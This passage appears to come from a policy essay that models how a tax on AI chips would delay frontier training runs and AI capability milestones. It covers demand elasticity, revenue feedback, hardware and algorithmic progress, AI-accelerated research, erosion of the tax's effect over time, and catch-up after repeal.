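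A government could avoid the forecasting by taxing a different base. In the table, each constant tax starts at the same level, with chips accounting for $60 of every $100 spent on compute. The calculations are based on launch prices continuing to rise by about 15 percent a year, as they have for Nvidia's data-centre GPUs.

| Value of m | At the start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
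|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sum per chip | 1.60 | 1.52 | 1.46 | 1.40 |
| Fixed percentage of the price | 1.60 | 1.60 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| Fixed sum per unit of computing performance | 1.60 | 1.89 | 2.33 | 2.98 |
| Percentage raised to cancel hardware progress | 1.00 | 1.49 | 2.22 | 3.31 |

A tax of a fixed sum per chip gets weaker over time because each new chip costs more and does far more work for the same tax. If the tax is instead a fixed sum per unit of performance, its effect grows, because it stays at $60 while the pre-tax price of that performance falls. The price of compute then can't fall below the tax, so a developer with a flat budget could never buy more than 1.67 times as much compute as it could before the tax, however good chips became.

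An announced schedule of increases would also change when developers buy. Without a tax, a developer that waits a year gets 49 percent more computing speed for its money. A tax that rises just fast enough to cancel that gain removes this reason to wait, and one that rises faster gives developers a reason to stockpile. Developers could therefore buy more chips in the first years of a rising tax than they would under a constant tax at the same rate.

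### The money loop

Developers with more compute can serve more customers, and the revenue helps them buy more compute. In a note on token taxes, felipecalerof lists this loop between revenue, investment and research as one cause of AI progress, and expects lower revenue to slow progress indirectly. A chip tax could also slow progress by reducing revenue.

Suppose a developer spends all of each year's revenue on compute the following year. It starts with $10 billion, a unit of compute costs $1, and each unit brings in $2 of revenue. Without a tax, it buys 10 billion units in the first year and earns $20 billion. In the second year the price falls to 67 cents, and it buys 29.8 billion units. With m at 1.6, it buys 6.25 billion units in the first year and earns $12.5 billion. In the second year a unit costs $1.07, and it buys only 11.6 billion. Its compute shortfall relative to the untaxed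 case grows from 37.5 percent in the first year to 61 percent in the second, and would reach 76 percent in the third.

In this example, the tax slows growth from 3-fold to 1.9-fold a year. But the example assumes that customers pay the same price no matter how little computing is for sale. If every developer has less to sell, prices should rise. Whether revenue falls, and by how much, depends on η, the price elasticity of demand for AI services.

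| η | Budget in the second year | Compute in the second year | Where the shortfall settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices never change | 37.5% less | 61% less | Keeps growing |
| 1.5 | 14.5% less | 47% less | 51% |
| 1 | No change | 37.5% less | 37.5% |
| 0.8 | 12% more | 30% less | 31% |

In the long run, the loop leaves developers with m^(−η) times the compute they would have had, so ε equals η. The loop can make the drop in compute larger, but growth eventually returns to its old rate unless prices can't rise at all. A developer facing an untaxed rival would be almost unable to raise its prices.

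Investors weaken the loop further by lending against revenue that developers have yet to earn. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Lenders soon committed nearly the whole sum, much of it before revenue jumped in 2026. They provided $34.5 billion for Google TPU systems that Anthropic will lease for five years. Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, guarantees much of the debt. Lenders charge 5.75 percent interest on the largest guaranteed part and 8.5 percent on the $4.5 billion without a guarantee.

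That difference in interest gives a rough idea of how much nervous lenders could add to the cost of compute. On a five-year loan, paying 8.5 percent interest instead of 5.75 percent raises the yearly payments by about 8 percent, far less than a 100 percent chip tax would. The greater danger to a developer is that lenders refuse to lend at all because they no longer expect its revenue to grow. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion to more than $40 billion in the year to August 2026, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). At that growth rate, a 37.5 percent loss of revenue would set the company back about five months.

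### Slower progress in chips and algorithms

If ε is 1, a 100 percent tax that sellers pass on in full reduces chip sales by 37.5 percent. Chipmakers pay for new designs and factories out of those sales, so they would have less money and less reason to invest in either. Nvidia's revenue roughly doubled in the year to October 2026. If it kept doubling every year, the tax would delay the company from reaching any given level of sales by about eight months.

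felipecalerof argues that hardware progress depends heavily on economies of scale and on what manufacturers learn by making chips, so a long period of weaker demand would slow it down. Suppose, as an extreme case, that all progress in price-performance came from the number of chips already made. Hardware would then fall behind schedule along with everything else, and only growing budgets could make up the lost compute. The formula for the delay becomes

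ε × ln(m) / b

where b is the part of growth that comes from larger budgets. At fivefold growth, the delay from a 100 percent tax rises from 3.5 to 4.7 months. At 2.5-fold growth, where hardware makes up more of the total, it rises from six months to eleven. These are upper limits, because chipmakers would do some of their research at any level of sales. Hardware progress also slows only for a while in this calculation. Once sales are growing at their old rate again, chips improve at their old rate too, but from further behind.

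A one-off loss of compute for experiments likewise sets algorithms back by only a few months. But if compute for experiments grows more slowly every year, algorithms also improve more slowly every year. The rising tax that cancels hardware progress reduces compute growth from fivefold to 3.4-fold a year. If algorithms would otherwise have improved 3.5-fold a year and depend only on experiments, they would now improve 2.6-fold. Effective compute would grow about 8.6-fold a year instead of 17.5-fold. Any given level of effective compute would take a third longer to reach, so a level due after three years would take four.

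### If compute growth slows anyway

Growth in training compute may slow for reasons unrelated to a tax, and the same tax would then delay runs longer. If it only doubles each year, a 100 percent tax with ε at 1 delays a run by about eight months instead of three and a half.

In 2025 Epoch AI argued that a slowdown was likely because bigger projects take longer. A developer can rent a few thousand GPUs almost at once. Buying tens of thousands takes about half a year, and hundreds of thousands often need a new data centre. At around $300 billion of compute, the industry may need new chip factories, which take four to five years to build. Epoch AI's best guess was that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between planning a project and using it. Investors would want to see what one stage earned before paying for the next, so the delays would accumulate.

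OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute at the time, and its spending was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would have had a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Epoch AI moved the date to about 2035 to account for longer lead times. That implies average growth of roughly 1.5-fold a year in dollars, or 2.3-fold in computing power if hardware keeps improving by 49 percent a year. At that rate, a 100 percent tax would delay runs by about seven months, far less than the five years that Epoch AI attributes to lead times.

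Epoch AI was sure there would be a slowdown but not how large it would be, and thought each tenfold step might add as little as four months. The slowdown has been hard to see since. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, compute spending at both OpenAI and Anthropic is growing faster than the forecast's starting rate. Epoch AI also finds that the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. But the next record may take longer. The largest known site has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100 chips, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. If nobody builds a larger one first, capacity would take nearly eleven months to double over the 14 months between the two records.

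Growth in total chip production has already slowed. The computing power of new chips grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown 2.5-fold a year since. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown but says they aren't statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation. A forum post, *Slowdown After 2028*, predicts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027 to 2029 than it does now, so another six years' worth of scaling at today's pace would take 20 to 25 years. If that slowdown applies to the logarithm of growth, annual growth in training compute would fall from fivefold to between 1.5- and 1.7-fold, not much more than hardware progress alone. A 100 percent tax would then delay frontier training runs by 10 to 14 months.

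The delay from a tax depends as much on why compute growth slows as on how much it slows. If growth slows because developers run out of money, a tax worsens the shortage, and the longer delays apply. If it slows because nobody can build factories and power stations any faster, the fixed-supply case applies again, and the tax might cause hardly any delay.

### How slower compute growth would delay AI's abilities

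Whitfill and colleagues used their model of algorithms, described earlier, to estimate how much later AI systems would reach certain abilities if compute growth slowed. They measured ability by "time horizon", a metric from the AI evaluation organisation METR. An AI system with a time horizon of one hour succeeds half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. From 2019 to 2025, the longest time horizon doubled every seven months.

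In that model, training compute and compute for experiments are fixed shares of total R&D compute, and growth in algorithmic efficiency is eventually proportional to growth in compute for experiments. Time horizon depends on effective compute. Over the period studied, total R&D compute and time horizon both grew at steady rates, which is possible only if each 1 percent rise in effective compute raised time horizon by a constant percentage. Growth in time horizon is then proportional to growth in total compute, so if compute growth halves, growth in time horizon halves too.

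Whitfill and colleagues checked the steady relationship with two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family differ in size but share the same algorithms, so differences in ability within a family should come mainly from compute. The comparison has 30 data points and covers about four orders of magnitude of training compute. Once they gave each family and benchmark its own starting level, a single slope explained 91 percent of the remaining variation, or 95 percent after they adjusted for models trained with an inefficient mix of model size and data. They estimate that ten times the compute multiplies the time horizon by about 2.8.

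The evidence is limited, as they acknowledge. They inferred most of the time horizons from scores on other benchmarks, and they measured the Llama models directly but less carefully than METR usually does. The gains flattened somewhat for the largest models. A steady relationship between compute and ability is also consistent with other theories of how algorithms improve, so the test supports only one part of the model.

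The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, as reported in September 2025. On those projections, compute grows at about its old rate until 2028 and more slowly after that. AI systems would then reach a one-month time horizon at a 50 percent success rate in 2033 instead of 2029. At an 80 percent success rate, they would reach it seven years later than the old trend implies. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them must come after the slowdown begins.

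In a version of the model where human researchers also contribute to algorithms and their numbers keep growing as before, halving compute growth reduces growth in time horizon by 45 percent instead of 50. In another version, where extra compute brings diminishing gains, the delay in reaching a one-week time horizon at 50 percent reliability is seven years instead of two. There are hints of such diminishing gains in the largest models.

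None of these delays comes from a tax. A constant tax would only delay every milestone by the same few months. To slow compute growth from fivefold to about 2.2-fold a year by taxation alone, with ε at 1, m would have to grow 2.2-fold every year, and the tax would reach about 1,700 percent after three years.

### Research by AI systems

The seven-year figure depends on the assumption that compute is the only limit on algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues say their forecast holds only until AI systems can keep improving software quickly without more chips.

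A year later, the assumption looks weaker. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on eleven weeks of work with the company's internal data and staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes its main results. On an index that combines many benchmarks, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the speedup, and guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of it.

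The finding is very uncertain. Other analyses of the data give 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, and including other developers' models gives 1.4 times. Most of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, and Anthropic redacted more than half of what METR found most informative. Progress had also accelerated earlier, around the time of the first reasoning models in late 2024, though Epoch AI found this on most but not all of the metrics it examined. Developers were then using more compute to run models and more reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, so that episode is weak evidence about research by AI.

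Even so, progress at Anthropic has probably sped up without a matching rise in training compute, which the simple proportional rule can't explain. Chips may still have contributed to the speedup, because AI agents that do research run on them too. Whitfill and colleagues' figures exclude the compute used to run models, and Anthropic may have got faster progress partly by giving more of that compute to its AI agents. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also forecasts that, "given enough compute", AI could one day design its own successor.

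The delay from a tax depends on how much of the AI-driven progress would disappear if developers had fewer chips. Suppose that effective compute normally grows 17.5-fold a year and that AI research doubles that growth rate on a log scale. If algorithms would improve just as fast with fewer chips, a 100 percent tax delays a given level of effective compute by only one month, down from two before the acceleration. If all algorithmic progress, including the work of AI agents, depends on compute, the delay is still three and a half months.

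The delay could become negligible if AI's acceleration of AI research compounded. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) calculates that a naive extrapolation of compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. One year of data can't show whether the gains will compound, but if they do, a forecast based on compute growth alone will greatly underestimate the speed of progress.

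### How a tax wears off

felipecalerof points out that a tax gets weaker as developers become willing to pay more for compute. A cap on training runs stays where it is until the government moves it. Under a tax, developers can train a larger model as soon as they think it worth the price. felipecalerof sees some benefit in this, because it relieves the pressure that builds up behind a fixed limit, but the cost is that "the brake erodes in severity over time".

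As developers become willing to pay more for compute, a tax restrains them less than a cap would. Its effect compared with having no tax depends on why their willingness to pay rises. Developers would have raised their budgets over the years anyway, and the delay formula already includes that growth. Larger budgets let them train larger models despite the tax, but they still train each one three and a half months later than they would have without it.

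The delay itself gets shorter only if developers become less sensitive to price, which could happen as models become more valuable. In the earlier example of a developer that orders compute a year ahead, ε fell from 0.47 to 0.19 when the revenue from each unit doubled from $3 to $6. At fivefold growth, the delay caused by a 100 percent tax would shrink from 1.8 months to less than one if ε fell from 0.5 to 0.2. To restore the original delay, the government would have to raise m from 1.6 to about 3.2, which takes a tax of roughly 370 percent. felipecalerof favours rates that a government can adjust as evidence comes in, and the government would need to make such an adjustment here.

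### Catching up after repeal

If a government repeals the tax, developers can buy chips at the old price again and make up much of the delay. felipecalerof calls the unrealized progress that accumulates during a restriction an "overhang" and the burst of growth after the restriction ends a "snapback". He expects the snapback to be partial, leaving AI somewhat less advanced than it would have been without the restriction.

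Suppose compute would have grown 2.5-fold a year and a 100 percent tax with ε at 1 lasts for three years. Developers then have 35 percent less compute than they would have had. After repeal, they spend as much on chips as they would have without the tax. The table shows the outcome if chipmakers can meet all of that demand, and the outcome if they can expand production only 2.5-fold a year from its taxed level.

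| Time since repeal | Shortfall and delay, unlimited supply | Shortfall and delay, limited supply |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35%, 5.7 months | 35%, 5.7 months |
| 1 year | 14%, 2.0 months | 37%, 6.0 months |
| 2 years | 6%, 0.8 months | 37%, 6.1 months |

With unlimited supply, compute grows 3.3-fold in the first year after repeal, faster than it ever would have without the tax. Most of the delay is gone within two years, because by then the chips that developers didn't buy under the tax would have been a small part of the total. But chipmakers would have to quadruple their output in a year for this to happen. If they can't, chips stay scarce, prices stay high and sellers keep the money that used to go to the government as tax. Those profits would encourage them to expand, but Epoch AI estimates that a major upgrade to an existing factory takes about two years. The catch-up would probably fall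 between the two columns and come later than the first one suggests.

When a chip tax ends, developers have less unused compute to help them catch up than they would after a pause in AI development. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models a pause during which chips keep piling up. At the start of the pause, a country six months behind the leader would need 12 months to reach the frozen frontier in secret. After two years of the pause, it would need less than six months. Under a chip tax, developers don't buy the extra chips, so they have no idle stock to switch on when the tax ends. They still benefit from better chip designs and from algorithms discovered in the meantime.

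Developers who expected the repeal would catch up faster. If they knew that a 100 percent tax would end in a year, they could get 2.4 times as much compute for their money by waiting, since the tax would be gone and hardware would have improved by 49 percent. Many would wait, so a temporary tax could cut chip sales more than a permanent one while it lasted, and lead to a larger rush of orders afterwards.

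felipecalerof doubts that the snapback would always be large. After a restriction of several years, weaker demand would have slowed hardware progress itself, so there would be less of it waiting for developers to use. He also notes that AI companies are already short of compute, in which case a restriction might not push demand below supply at all. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) supports that second doubt. It estimates that the world's capacity to produce tokens grows three- to fourfold a year, while demand seems to grow about tenfold. If the shortage is that severe, a tax would delay developers so little that they would have little to catch up with after its repeal.
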